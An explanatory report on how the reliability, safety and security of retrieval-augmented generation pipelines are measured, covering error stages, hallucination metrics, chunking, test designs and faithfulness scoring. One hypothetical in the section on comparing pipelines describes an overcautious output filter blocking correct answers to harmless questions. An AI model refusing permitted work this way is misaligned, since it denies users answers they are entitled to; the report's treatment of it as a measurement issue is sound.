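# Standardized Metrics for the Safety and Reliability of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems

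## What is a retrieval-augmented pipeline, and what makes a metric standard?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique in which a large language model answers a question using documents that a search component fetches when the question arrives. A firm can use it to answer customers from its own manuals without retraining the model each time a manual changes. Researchers at Meta AI introduced the technique in 2020 with a two-part design, in which a retriever finds passages and a generator writes the answer. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) still uses that design as the baseline for its survey of 128 highly cited studies. Working systems usually have more parts. A *pipeline* is the whole system: the document collection, the step that splits the documents, the retriever, the reranker, the assembly of the prompt, the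 generator and any filters.

Vendors and researchers publish scores for pipelines' accuracy, harmful output, and resistance to attack. Whether two pipelines' scores can be compared depends on how the pipelines differ and on exactly what the scores measure.

### One question, six stages

For *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline to resemble those in industrial use. They asked it "What platform did Sunrise Holidays introduce in April 2019?", a question from DragonBall, a public test set covering finance, law and medicine. The right answer is an online booking platform, but the pipeline replied that the platform "is not specified".

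The problem began during chunking and indexing, before any user had asked a question. A pipeline first splits each document into chunks, which it stores and retrieves as single units. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Builders choose the chunk size, whether neighbouring chunks overlap, whether to cut at a fixed length or at paragraph and topic boundaries, and which embedding model to use. In this case, the pipeline cut the document just after the sentence that named the online booking platform, so the chunk that reached the generator began with the next sentence, about the launch of "this user-friendly platform".

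The retriever then compares the question with the indexed chunks and returns the few that match best. Some retrievers score shared words (usually with BM25), some compare embeddings, and hybrids do both. Builders also choose how many chunks to return. Leung and colleagues describe a question about the financing of two companies, Vanguard Media Group and Energex Corp., for which every top-ranked chunk concerned only one of them. The generator filled in the missing information by presenting Vanguard's purchase of a film studio as its financing.

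Many pipelines then add a reranker, a model that rescores the retrieved chunks against the question and passes on only the highest-scoring ones. Builders decide whether to use one, which model to use and where to set the cut-off. In one question about court records, the pipeline retrieved the chunk containing a defendant's eight-year sentence, but the chunk fell below the reranker's cut-off. The answer named the other defendant, who was sentenced to four years, as having the longer sentence.

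The remaining documents then go into the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) writes this step as $x_{\text{RAG}} = T(x, R_k(x))$, where $x$ is the user's question, $R_k(x)$ is the $k$ documents that the retriever picked, and $T$ is the template that joins them. The wording of $T$, the order of the documents and any instruction to admit ignorance all vary between systems. This step can also lose the answer. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) lists failures from three working systems. *Creating a Taxonomy for Retrieval Augmented Generation Applications* (2024) describes one of them, "not in context", as a fault in consolidating the documents after retrieval.

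The generator writes the answer. Builders pick the model and its settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the wording is. In Leung and colleagues' pipeline, the generator was asked how much a company called Green Fields had raised in December 2018, and it answered that the company had raised nothing. The retrieved context (the text the retriever passes to the generator) covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, so the correct response was that the question could not be answered.

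The output filter, or guardrail, comes last. It is often another language model that labels the draft answer safe or unsafe before the user gets it. Builders choose the filter, its list of hazards, and whether it receives the question alone or with the retrieved documents. In a study of 54,179 answers to harmful queries, She and colleagues ran five guardrail models on each answer twice, once with the question alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages added. The verdict changed in 8.4 percent of cases on average, although the answer was the same. The team checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand, and in 64 percent of them the guardrail was right without the documents and wrong with them.

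Leung and colleagues counted 832 wrong answers on DragonBall's 3,108 English questions. Their automated classifier, which has no separate class for prompt assembly or filtering, attributed 239 of these to chunking, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to generation. The exact split is uncertain because the classifier often disagreed with human annotators, but the annotators attributed an even smaller share to generation, 93 of the 377 errors they confirmed. By either count, at least two-thirds of the errors began before the generation stage, so a score attributed to the language model in a RAG system largely measures the rest of the pipeline.

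### Reliability, safety and security

The "safety" of a RAG system can mean any of three things. *Reliability* means the answers are correct, supported by the documents and consistent from one run to the next. *Safety* means the output does no harm. *Security* means the pipeline withstands an adversary and does not leak protected documents.

A pipeline can be safe, reliable or secure without being all three. One that refuses every request is safe but useless. One that quotes a confidential personnel file word for word has given a correct, fully supported and nontoxic answer, but has failed at security. The same wrong drug dose, in identical text, is a reliability failure if a bad chunk boundary caused it and a security failure if somebody planted a false document in the collection.

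The output alone often doesn't show which property failed, so identifying it requires knowing how the test was set up. Leung and colleagues exclude adversarial inputs and faults in the document collection from their error classes, so theirs is a study of reliability. She and colleagues used only harmless passages and distinguished their work from research on poisoned collections, so their result concerns safety without an attacker. Security metrics such as attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, mean little unless the tester also states the attacker's access and budget.

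Official guidance does not always use the same categories. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists five risks under the heading "baseline safety and reliability": hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision making, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. That grouping is reasonable for a pre-launch checklist, because a deployer may have to test for all five, and IMDA sets out separate tests for each. But averaging the results into a single score would let less data leakage offset invented answers.

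### Six things a standard metric fixes

Consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice that the US standards institute published in January 2026. A metric is standard if two testers who have never spoken would measure the same thing with it. For that, it has to fix six things:

- the property measured
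- the unit counted, such as a whole answer or a single claim
- the test questions
- the conditions: documents, prompt and settings
- the judge, or whatever else labels the outputs
- the aggregation, meaning the rule that turns many labels into one number

Much of this appears in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. The Network asks evaluators to define the property before they start and to document their prompts, settings, graders and aggregation. It is strictest about scoring, where criteria and graders should always be the same for every system compared. Prompts may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do.

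A standard metric can have different pass marks for different applications. IMDA concludes that no single baseline would suit every application, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a customer enquiry desk.

### What "hallucination rate" can mean

A hallucination is, loosely, something a model made up. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) asks what someone has measured when they claim to have reduced hallucinations by 40 percent. Several of the studies below test models that label text or describe images and have nothing to do with RAG, but they also report their results as measurements of hallucination.

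In an example with invented numbers, a pipeline receives 100 questions. It answers 70 correctly and 20 wrongly, with no sign of doubt, and replies "I don't know" to the other 10.

The first thing left open is the *property* being measured. The rate is 20 percent if a hallucination is a confident error, and 30 percent if it is any failure to give the right answer. Researchers disagree on this definition. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

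Early work used "hallucination" for text unfaithful to a given source, and later work also used it for text that is false about the world. In RAG, this is the difference between faithfulness (whether the retrieved context supports the answer's claims) and correctness (whether the answer agrees with a trusted reference). The Sunrise Holidays reply was faithful to its chunks but failed to give the right answer.

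The choice of property can even reverse the direction of a result. Leung and colleagues improved their pipeline by cutting documents at sentence boundaries and passing more chunks to the generator, and wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. Answers that their classifier labelled as fabricated rose from 34 to 53. With wrong answers as hallucinations, the rate dropped from 27 to 17 percent of questions. With fabrications only, it went up, from 1.1 to 1.7 percent. (The classifier matched human labels for the type of error just 40.3 percent of the time, so the rise may be noise.)

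The error rate also depends on the *unit* counted. Suppose each of the 90 answers in the worked example makes four claims, and each wrong answer contains exactly one false claim. The confident errors are still 20 percent when counted by answer, but 20 out of 360, or 5.6 percent, when counted by claim. Both kinds of count are in use. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives each response a single yes or no, while *SEER* (2025), a benchmark in which models pick out the passages of a text that express emotion, counts each extracted span.

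The mix of *test questions* can change the error rate more than either. If 20 of the 100 questions have no answer in the document collection, and 12 of the 20 confident errors fall on them, the error rate is 60 percent on unanswerable questions and 10 percent on the rest. The same pipeline would have a 35 percent error rate on a test set split evenly between the two kinds. *Tone Matters* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, asks only for details that are missing or illegible, so any specific answer is a hallucination. Its benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates on ordinary questions.

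*Conditions* include the prompt. In *SEER*, one small model had a hallucination rate of 16.3 percent under a basic retrieval prompt, while the models given a "highlight" prompt stayed at or below about 5 percent. Kim and colleagues found that a model can answer some questions incorrectly as first worded but correctly when they are paraphrased without added information. For a pipeline, the conditions also include the documents and every choice described in the six stages above.

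A person, a model or a set of rules must then label each output. A *judge* is a model that does this, usually a large language model given written criteria and sometimes a reference answer. It is cheaper than human labelling but makes mistakes, and the Network advises testers to check it against human labels on a representative sample. Rules can replace judges, but they also differ in what they count as a hallucination. *SEER* marks a span as hallucinated if it does not appear word for word in the source, ignoring case and punctuation. For open-ended questions, *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing* counts a response as a hallucination only if it resembles a listed wrong answer or the judge flags it.

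The usual check on a judge is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Leung and colleagues' stage classifier agreed with the human annotators on 57.8 percent of 377 errors. Chance alone would give about 28 percent, so kappa is about 0.41.

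That leaves *aggregation*. *Hatevolution* (2025), a study of hate-speech benchmarks, uses "hallucination" for any answer that does not follow the instruction, and tests models on pairs of sentences, an original and an altered version. The same answers from FLAN-Alpaca-large give a hallucination rate of 33.53 percent if a pair counts whenever the model fails on either sentence, and 25.29 percent if only failures on the altered sentence count. Repeated runs raise the same problem, because a question that a pipeline gets wrong in one run out of five adds 0.2 to the average number of errors per run, but 1 to a count of questions that ever went wrong.

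## Why are scores from different pipelines hard to compare, and what can be held constant?

Scores from different RAG systems may not be comparable even when the metric's property, unit and judge are specified exactly, because the test conditions include each system's own parts. Suppose one vendor reports 85 percent correct answers and another 78. The seven-point difference may come from a better language model, but it may also come from a smaller document collection or a longer prompt. *In-Situ Eval*, by Garimella, Roy and colleagues, lists several obstacles to a fair comparison: people prepare the data ad hoc, don't explain how they sampled it, and set parameters differently in each implementation. Readers can't always correct for these differences afterwards. Brown and colleagues recorded the chunking method, retriever, embedding model and generator of the studies in their review, but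 had to leave out any component that a paper didn't mention.

### What differs between two pipelines

The document collection determines how hard the search is. Park, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE*, assembled a test set of 7,560 questions, each of which a single chunk of Wikipedia can answer. Cutting up the whole encyclopedia gave them 16.5 million chunks. They kept 37,800 of these, about 0.2 percent, to make the test cheap to run. The best retriever they tried, nv-embed-v2, found 96 percent of the relevant chunks in its top five. It would probably find fewer in the full encyclopedia, where far more chunks compete for the same five places. (The small pool is harder than a random sample of the same size, because it includes near misses for each question.)

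Two pipelines can split the same collection into different chunks. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) compares chunking methods on several kinds of text. In legal documents, grouping whole paragraphs put relevant content among the top five results for about 78 percent of questions, compared with about 54 percent for a method that split the text wherever the similarity between sentences dropped. Stated chunk sizes can also be in different units. A limit of 512 means tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads, in *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (2026), but words in *RAGMark* (2026), which describes a test harness for RAG pipelines. Because an English word often takes more than one token, a 512-word limit can allow longer chunks than a 512-token limit.

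The number of chunks also affects scores, which can rise or fall as chunks are added. More chunks raise the chance that the answer is among them, but they also bring in text that can mislead the generator. When Park and colleagues went from three chunks to five, nv-embed-v2's recall rose from 93 to 96 percent. They also measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly both from the retriever's chunks and from the right chunk alone. With the extra chunks, this share fell from 66.2 to 63.0 percent for Llama-2-7B and stayed almost level for GPT-4o, at 80.4 and 80.5 percent. Both models are old, and a current one may handle the extra text better, but a tester would have to check that.

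The token budget is the amount of retrieved text given to the generator, calculated by multiplying the number of chunks by their size. If a paper reports "top five" without a chunk size, readers can't calculate the budget, because five chunks can total 500 tokens or 4,000.

The prompt affects the form of the answer as well as its content. One of the pipelines in *RAGMark* calls the generator twice for each question, first to write an expanded answer and then to give a short fact. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ten chunks, generation took 867 milliseconds in the first pass and 102 in the second. If the tester scores by exact match, which requires an answer identical to the reference, the expanded answer fails even when it is right. Two pipelines with the same information can therefore get very different scores because only one was instructed to answer briefly.

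Scores also depend on what the generator already knows. Without any documents, GPT-4o answered 45.8 percent of the MIRAGE questions correctly and Llama-2-7B answered 6.6 percent. A pipeline built on GPT-4o could therefore get nearly half the questions right without its retriever. These percentages aren't a general measure of memorized knowledge, because Park and colleagues had already dropped the questions that another model, Llama-3.1-8B, could answer unaided. But the problem isn't limited to MIRAGE. A pipeline that does well on Wikipedia questions may do poorly on a firm's private manuals, which its generator has never seen.

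A filter can change a pipeline's score even when the generator's answers stay the same. If a generator answers 90 of 100 harmless questions correctly and an overcautious filter blocks ten of the correct answers, the pipeline scores 80 percent with the filter on and 90 percent with it off. Comparing one vendor's unfiltered model with another's filtered product therefore partly measures the filter. The filter's behaviour can also depend on the retriever, since She and colleagues found that adding harmless documents changed some guardrail verdicts.

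That dependence is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one part of a pipeline varies with the choice of another. The five-chunk setting is another example, because it hurt only one of the two generators. Interactions are the main reason why nobody can make two published scores comparable by subtracting a fixed amount for each difference between the pipelines.

### Counting chunks and counting tokens

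Testers can avoid some of these problems by scoring the retriever directly. The usual scores are precision and recall at $k$, where $k$ is the number of chunks retrieved. If $C$ is the set of relevant chunks and $R_k$ the set of retrieved ones, precision is $|C \cap R_k| / k$, the share of retrieved chunks that are relevant. Recall is $|C \cap R_k| / |C|$, the share of relevant chunks that the retriever found. A looser score, the hit rate at $k$, is the share of questions for which the retriever found at least one relevant chunk.

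Precision at $k$ can't reach 100 percent when a question has fewer than $k$ relevant chunks. If only one chunk in the collection is relevant, a perfect retriever that returns five has a precision of 20 percent. In MIRAGE, nv-embed-v2's precision fell from 79 percent at one chunk to 23 percent at five, while its recall rose from 72 to 96 percent. The questions have about 1.2 relevant chunks each on average, so 23 percent is close to the maximum for five chunks, and the drop doesn't mean the retriever became worse.

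A bigger problem is that chunk counts give long and short chunks equal weight. Precision and recall can instead be calculated from tokens. If $T_{rel}$ is the set of tokens in the relevant passage and $T_{ret}$ is the set of tokens in the retrieved chunks, token precision is $|T_{rel} \cap T_{ret}| / |T_{ret}|$ and token recall is $|T_{rel} \cap T_{ret}| / |T_{rel}|$.

In a hypothetical example, the relevant passage has 60 tokens and lies entirely within one chunk in both pipelines, and no chunks overlap.

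| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks retrieved | 5 of 100 tokens | 5 of 500 tokens |
| Text passed to the generator | 500 tokens | 2,500 tokens |
| Hit | yes | yes |
| Chunk precision | 20% | 20% |
| Token recall | 100% | 100% |
| Token precision | 12% | 2.4% |

On chunk scores the pipelines tie. On token precision A is five times better, but only because it retrieved a fifth as much text.

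At an equal budget of 500 tokens, A keeps all five of its chunks and B keeps one. B then matches A, with 12 percent precision and full recall, if its retriever ranked the relevant chunk first, and otherwise scores zero on both. Over a whole test set, B's result depends on how often the relevant chunk comes first. If that chunk is in B's top five for 90 questions out of 100 but in first place for only 60, B's token recall falls from 90 percent to 60, while A's doesn't change. The tester could also raise A's budget to 2,500 tokens, which lets A retrieve 25 chunks. Both pipelines then have a token precision of 2.4 percent on the original question, and on harder questions A has 20 more chunks that might contain the passage.

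Real data show a similar effect. Chroma's *evaluating chunking*, a report from a company that makes a database for embeddings, applies token scores to 472 questions on five small collections. With five chunks retrieved, recall was 89.7 percent for fixed-length chunks of 400 tokens and 86.7 percent for chunks of 200, so the larger size looks better. The appendix also has results for ten chunks, which allow a comparison at an equal budget of 2,000 tokens. The order then reversed, with a recall of 93.1 percent for ten small chunks and 89.7 percent for five large ones, while precision was nearly the same (2.8 and 2.7 percent). However, recall varied a great deal between questions, and each gap is at most about two standard errors (a measure of the variation to expect by chance), so this reversal could be noise.

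Token scores require the relevant text to be marked first. In Chroma's test, a language model wrote the questions and picked the supporting excerpts, and nobody searched the collection for other passages that could also answer the questions. A pipeline that retrieved one of those passages would get no credit for it, so the low precision figures are probably slight underestimates.

The names of these scores aren't standard either. Both Chroma and *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) report intersection over union, the number of tokens that are both relevant and retrieved divided by the number that are either. In the denominator, Chroma counts a token twice if it appears in two overlapping chunks, to penalize redundancy, while the chunk-filtering study counts it once. For two 100-token chunks that share 50 tokens and together contain the whole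 60-token relevant passage, Chroma's method gives 30 percent and the chunk-filtering study's gives 40 percent. *EVE* (2026), which describes a language model system for Earth observation, defines "passage recall" as the fraction of retrieved chunks that contain at least one relevant token, which is precision by the definitions above.

*When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* accounts for differences in chunking by mapping each chunk's score back to its source document, so that it can score every chunking method against the same list of correct documents. This works for comparing retrievers, but a document-level hit doesn't guarantee that the generator received the answer. A document-level score would count the Sunrise Holidays case as a success because the pipeline retrieved the wrong chunk from the right document.

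Knowing the best score any retriever could get from a given set of chunks also helps separate retrieval problems from chunking problems. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* estimates this score by using the reference passage to pick the chunks that cover it best. Chroma calculates a similar limit on precision, assuming that the retriever finds every chunk containing a relevant excerpt. The limit was 4.7 percent for 800-token chunks that overlap by half and 21 percent for 200-token chunks with no overlap. A low limit is due to the chunking, so only the gap between the limit and the actual score can be blamed on the retriever.

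### Four test designs

The simplest way to compare whole pipelines is to treat each as a black box, sending every system the same questions and scoring only the answers. SCARF, a tool presented in *A System for Comprehensive Assessment of RAG Frameworks* (2025), tests deployed pipelines this way. The method works even on commercial products whose internals are secret, and it covers everything a user would encounter, including filters. It can show that one system answered more questions correctly than another, but it can't show why. Leung and colleagues, for example, changed the chunk boundaries and the number of chunks in their pipeline at the same time. A tester who saw only the drop in wrong answers could not tell which change had helped, or whether one had made the answers worse.

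Testing pipelines on a shared document collection removes one large source of doubt when comparing their scores. In the RAG track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST runs, every team searches the same set of web documents and answers the same questions. Assessors then score the answers, partly by the individual facts, or nuggets, that they contain. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) lists a selection of results in which full pipelines range from 0.27 to 0.50 on the first of two scores. Since every team had the same documents, that spread could still come from differences in the chunks, retriever, prompt or generator, but not in the collection.

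TREC holds more constant in a second task, augmented generation, in which the organizers supply the retrieved passages and the teams only write the answers. One team, cfdalab, entered both tasks with two versions of its system, and the run names suggest that one used a GPT model and the other a Llama model. With supplied passages, the GPT run scored 0.38 and the Llama run 0.33. When the team did its own retrieval, the scores were 0.37 and 0.27, so the gap doubled. One possible reason is that the team's retrieval steps also used the language model. A black-box test would not have allowed this comparison, though a single pair of runs offers only a hint.

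A stronger design changes one component and keeps the others fixed. Park and colleagues did this with five generators, several retrievers and different numbers of retrieved chunks, testing 60 configurations in all. The table shows some of the results with five chunks retrieved. Each entry is the percentage of questions that the generator answered correctly both when given the retriever's chunks and when given only the right chunk.

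| Generator | Contriever | BGE-Base | nv-embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46.2 | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.6 | 74.6 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 78.4 | 80.5 |

Within a row only the retriever changes, so the tester can attribute the difference in scores to it. Replacing Contriever with nv-embed-v2 raised Llama-2-7B's score by 17 points and GPT-4o's by 12. Scores rose in all three rows, which is good evidence that nv-embed-v2 is the better retriever for this collection. But the size of the gain depends on the generator as well as the retriever, and a study that tried only one generator would have wrongly credited the whole gain to the retriever. Comparing whole pipelines can also be badly misleading about their parts, since GPT-4o with the worst retriever in the grid beat Llama-2-7B with the best.

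Swapping one part at a time takes many runs and requires access to the pipeline's internals. To score a part directly, the tester also needs labels for that part's output. *mmRAG* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supplies such labels for questions from six datasets that cover text, tables and knowledge graphs. Its relevance labels let a tester score the retriever separately from query routing, the step that decides which source to search.

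The fourth design removes the retriever. The tester gives the generator an oracle context, which is known to contain the answer, so any remaining errors come from the generator or from faulty labels. Park and colleagues tested each generator with no documents, with the oracle chunk alone, and with a fixed mixture of five chunks that included a relevant one.

| Generator | No documents | Mixed context | Oracle context |
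|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.6% | 74.2% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 15.8% | 80.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.4% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.0% | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.8% | 87.5% | 91.1% |

GPT-4o leads Llama-2-7B by 39 points without documents, but by only 8 when both are given the oracle chunk. Most of the 39-point lead came from memorized knowledge, which matters much less once both models have the right text. Qwen2-7B, which scored almost as low as Llama-2-7B without documents, comes within a point of GPT-4o with the oracle chunk.

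Oracle results also help separate a complete pipeline's retrieval errors from its other errors. GPT-4o with Contriever and five chunks failed on 31.5 percent of the questions by the stricter measure in the grid. Questions that GPT-4o answered correctly when given only the oracle chunk account for 22.7 of those 31.5 points. Nearly three-quarters of the failures therefore come from what the retriever returned, either because it missed the relevant chunk or because it included distracting ones alongside it. The remaining failures would occur even with a perfect retriever.

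Park and colleagues' design cannot support their conclusion that the ability to use context depends solely on the language model. They define "context insensitivity" as failing both without documents and with the oracle chunk, and "context misinterpretation" as succeeding without documents but failing with the oracle chunk. They base the conclusion on the fact that each rate was the same for every retriever, but neither test involves a retriever, so the rates could not have differed.

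The oracle scores are also probably somewhat high. To check that a chunk answered its question, Park and colleagues kept only cases where Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly from the retrieved chunks, which removes questions that are hard to answer even with the relevant text. Every oracle context contains an answer, so the design can't test whether a generator would report that the answer is missing.

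### What the test harnesses isolate, and what they leave out

Running such designs by hand is slow, so several groups have built harnesses, software that lets a tester swap parts of a pipeline by editing a configuration file. Two of the most recent focus on speed and hardware. *RAGPerf* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates embedding, indexing, retrieval, reranking and generation. It logs throughput, latency, memory and processor use, along with three accuracy scores (context recall, query accuracy and factual consistency). It can also insert, update and delete documents during a test, which most benchmarks with a frozen collection don't attempt. In its text pipeline, the generator took up most of the response time, so the choice of database made little difference to the total. In a pipeline for page images, the reranker had to fetch whole documents, with about 90 lookups each time on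 average, so the database's speed mattered a great deal.

*RAGMark* covers embedding, retrieval, reranking, compression of the retrieved text, and generation. For every question, it logs each stage's time, energy and memory use, and the token count before and after each cut to the text. It scores answers by exact match and by three measures of similarity to a reference answer. All configurations get the same random sample of 400 questions from each dataset, so an unusually hard sample affects them all alike. Earlier toolkits such as FlashRAG and BERGEN also compare the accuracy of different pipelines, but *RAGMark* notes that they don't focus on measuring each stage.

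The clearest interaction in the *RAGMark* results is in energy use. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ten retrieved chunks, the basic pipeline used 157.5 joules per question on the main processor. Adding only a reranker cut this to 75.5 joules, adding only compression cut it to 85.7, and adding both cut it to 52.9, a saving of 66 percent.

In *RAGMark*, the energy savings from reranking and compression overlap. Compression saved 72 joules in the basic pipeline but only 23 once a reranker was in place, because the reranker had already removed much of the text that compression would have shortened. *RAGMark* describes the benefits as compounding, and the combination does use the least energy, but adding the separately measured savings would predict a pipeline that uses less than 4 joules. Accuracy effects could overlap in the same way, which is a reason to test promising changes together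 before claiming a combined benefit.

Neither harness lists a measure of harmful output, data leakage or resistance to attack, so their current scores can't show that a system is safe. RAGPerf's factual consistency metric comes closest, but it measures reliability. *RAGMark* reports that reranking changed the similarity between answers and references by less than 0.02, and concludes that the savings don't sacrifice quality. But a dropped chunk might have held the warning that made an answer safe to follow, and a similarity score averaged over trivia questions would not show that it was missing. The harnesses could support a safety test, since *RAGMark* already logs each question, and a tester could add a harm label to each entry.

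### Is a controlled pipeline still a real one?

A vendor whose system does badly in a controlled test can fairly object that the test did not measure the product as sold. The vendor chose the chunk size to suit the retriever and the number of chunks to suit the generator, and the tester overrode those choices.

The MIRAGE results give this objection some support. With nv-embed-v2 as the retriever, GPT-4o led Llama-2-7B by 14 points when both received three chunks and by 17 points when both received five. A setting can therefore be the same for every model and still favour one of them, in this case the model that copes better with surplus text. A builder who used Llama-2-7B would have picked three chunks.

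The usual reply is that the two kinds of test serve different purposes. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026), a review of RAG architectures, argues that evaluators need both component-level and end-to-end tests to find out where a pipeline's performance is limited. A hospital choosing between two products needs to know how each behaves as sold, with the vendor's own settings and the filters on. It has little use for knowing that one product's generator would do better with the other's retriever. An engineer who has to reduce the error rate needs that kind of information, and Xu and colleagues criticize end-to-end scores as opaque because they don't provide it.

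The reply is right, but it gives component results a narrower meaning than they often get. The grid shows that nv-embed-v2 beat Contriever on one Wikipedia collection with the generators tested. The same swap may not help a legal archive with a different chunk size, and the only way to find out is to run the test there. The objection applies less to an oracle test, because nobody presents it as a realistic system. An oracle test shows roughly how much of the error would remain if retrieval were perfect.

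A tester can also fix only the collection, the questions, the judge and a token budget, and let each builder choose everything else. Vendors then can't object to an imposed chunk size, and no pipeline gains an advantage merely by processing more text. TREC's full RAG task is close to this, though a shared collection alone doesn't give every pipeline the same token budget. TREC's augmented-generation task holds retrieval constant, so a team that enters both tasks can see how its own retrieval changes the result.

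## How is factuality measured, and why do tools disagree about it?

Even when two pipelines search the same documents under the same token budget, testers can't compare their factuality scores unless the scores measure the same thing. Some tools measure faithfulness and others measure correctness. Tools also split answers into different units, and they score claims differently when the context neither supports nor contradicts them.

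In an invented example, two pipelines answer a question about a shop's returns policy, and the reference answer lists six facts. Answer A makes five claims. Three are true, and the retrieved context supports them. The fourth is false, but an outdated policy document in the context supports it. The fifth is false and has no support. Answer A covers three of the six facts. Answer B makes one claim, which is true, has support in the context and covers one of the six facts.

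### Scoring the two answers

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) defines faithfulness as $F = |V|/|S|$, where $S$ is the set of claims in the answer and $V$ is the subset that the retrieved context supports. The score needs no reference answer, so a tester can calculate it for questions that nobody has answered by hand.

Correctness does need a reference. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, measure it with two shares. Claim precision is the share of the answer's claims that follow from the reference, and claim recall is the share of the reference's claims that follow from the answer:

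$$P = \frac{\text{answer claims found in the reference}}{\text{all answer claims}} \qquad R = \frac{\text{reference claims found in the answer}}{\text{all reference claims}}$$

They combine the two as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either share is low.

Nugget recall works like claim recall, but it uses a list of required facts, called nuggets, instead of a reference answer. It is the fraction of the listed nuggets that the answer covers. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) splits the work into nugget creation, which produces the list, and nugget assignment, which checks an answer against it. Either a person or a model can do each step.

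| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Claim precision | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Claim or nugget recall | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

B scores higher than A on faithfulness and precision but lower on recall and F1, so a vendor can determine which one ranks higher by choosing the metric.

Real pipelines also rank differently depending on the metric. Ru and colleagues combined two retrievers with four generators and tested the eight pipelines on 4,162 questions from ten domains. BM25 with GPT-4 came last on faithfulness, at 87.9 percent, but second on both precision and F1. E5-Mistral with Mixtral came second on faithfulness, at 95.2 percent, but fifth on F1. These models are old, but the problem remains with newer ones because the scores measure different things.

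Claim precision treats a claim as incorrect whenever the reference doesn't contain it, even if the claim is true. If answer A added two true claims about delivery times that the reference leaves out, its precision would fall from 0.60 to 0.43. The best pipeline in Ru and colleagues' test had a precision of 62 percent, but some of the remaining 38 percent of its claims may have been true.

Pipelines that cite their sources need another pair of scores. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to, and citation recall is the share of the answer's sentences that have a supporting citation. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* describes weighted versions, in which each sentence gets a weight $w_i$ for full, partial or no support from the document it cites:

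$$P_{\text{cite}} = \frac{\sum w_i}{\text{citations judged}} \qquad R_{\text{cite}} = \frac{\sum w_i}{\text{sentences in the answer}}$$

For example, suppose an answer has five sentences, and four of them cite a document. The documents fully support two of those four sentences, partially support one and don't support the other. If partial support counts as half, the total is 2.5, so citation precision is 2.5/4, or 0.63, and citation recall is 2.5/5, or 0.50.

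Citation scores can differ sharply from faithfulness scores. An answer with no citations has a citation recall of zero, even if the retrieved context supports every word. The TREC assessors look only at the first document each sentence cites, so a sentence gets no credit if only its second citation supports it. TruLens, an open-source evaluation library, separately checks for misattribution, where a claim cites one passage but a different one supports it. On the default scale, a single misattributed claim gives the whole answer a zero.

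### Where claim splitting and claim checking go wrong

Most of these scores depend on a language model that splits the answer into claims and then checks each one. In the version Es and colleagues describe, the model receives the question and the answer and writes one or more statements for each sentence of the answer. It then receives the retrieved context and the list of statements, and gives a short explanation and a yes-or-no verdict for each statement.

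Ragas' current documentation page, *Faithfulness*, uses the example answer "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879." The context describes him as German-born but gives his birthday as 14 March. Ragas splits the answer into two statements, one about the country and one about the date. The context supports only the first, so faithfulness is 0.5.

That 0.5 depends on how the splitter divides the sentence into claims, even though the answer's single error stays the same. If the splitter had kept the sentence whole, the only claim would have failed and the score would have been zero. If it had also listed "Einstein was born" as a claim, two out of three would have passed, for a score of 0.67. The way the reference is split also affects scores. If a splitter divided two of the returns policy's six facts in half, making eight, and answer A had left out both, A's recall would fall from 0.50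 to 0.38.

Long answers make this worse, because the formula gives every claim equal weight. An answer that states one wrong drug dose and nine supported background facts has a faithfulness of 0.9. TruLens drops trivial sentences such as greetings before scoring, but it still scores facts that are true but irrelevant.

Splitters can also change what an answer means. If the splitter drops the condition from "Refunds take five days if you paid by card", the checker may reject a claim that the pipeline never made. "It expires in May" can't be checked unless the splitter replaces "it" with the name of the thing that expires.

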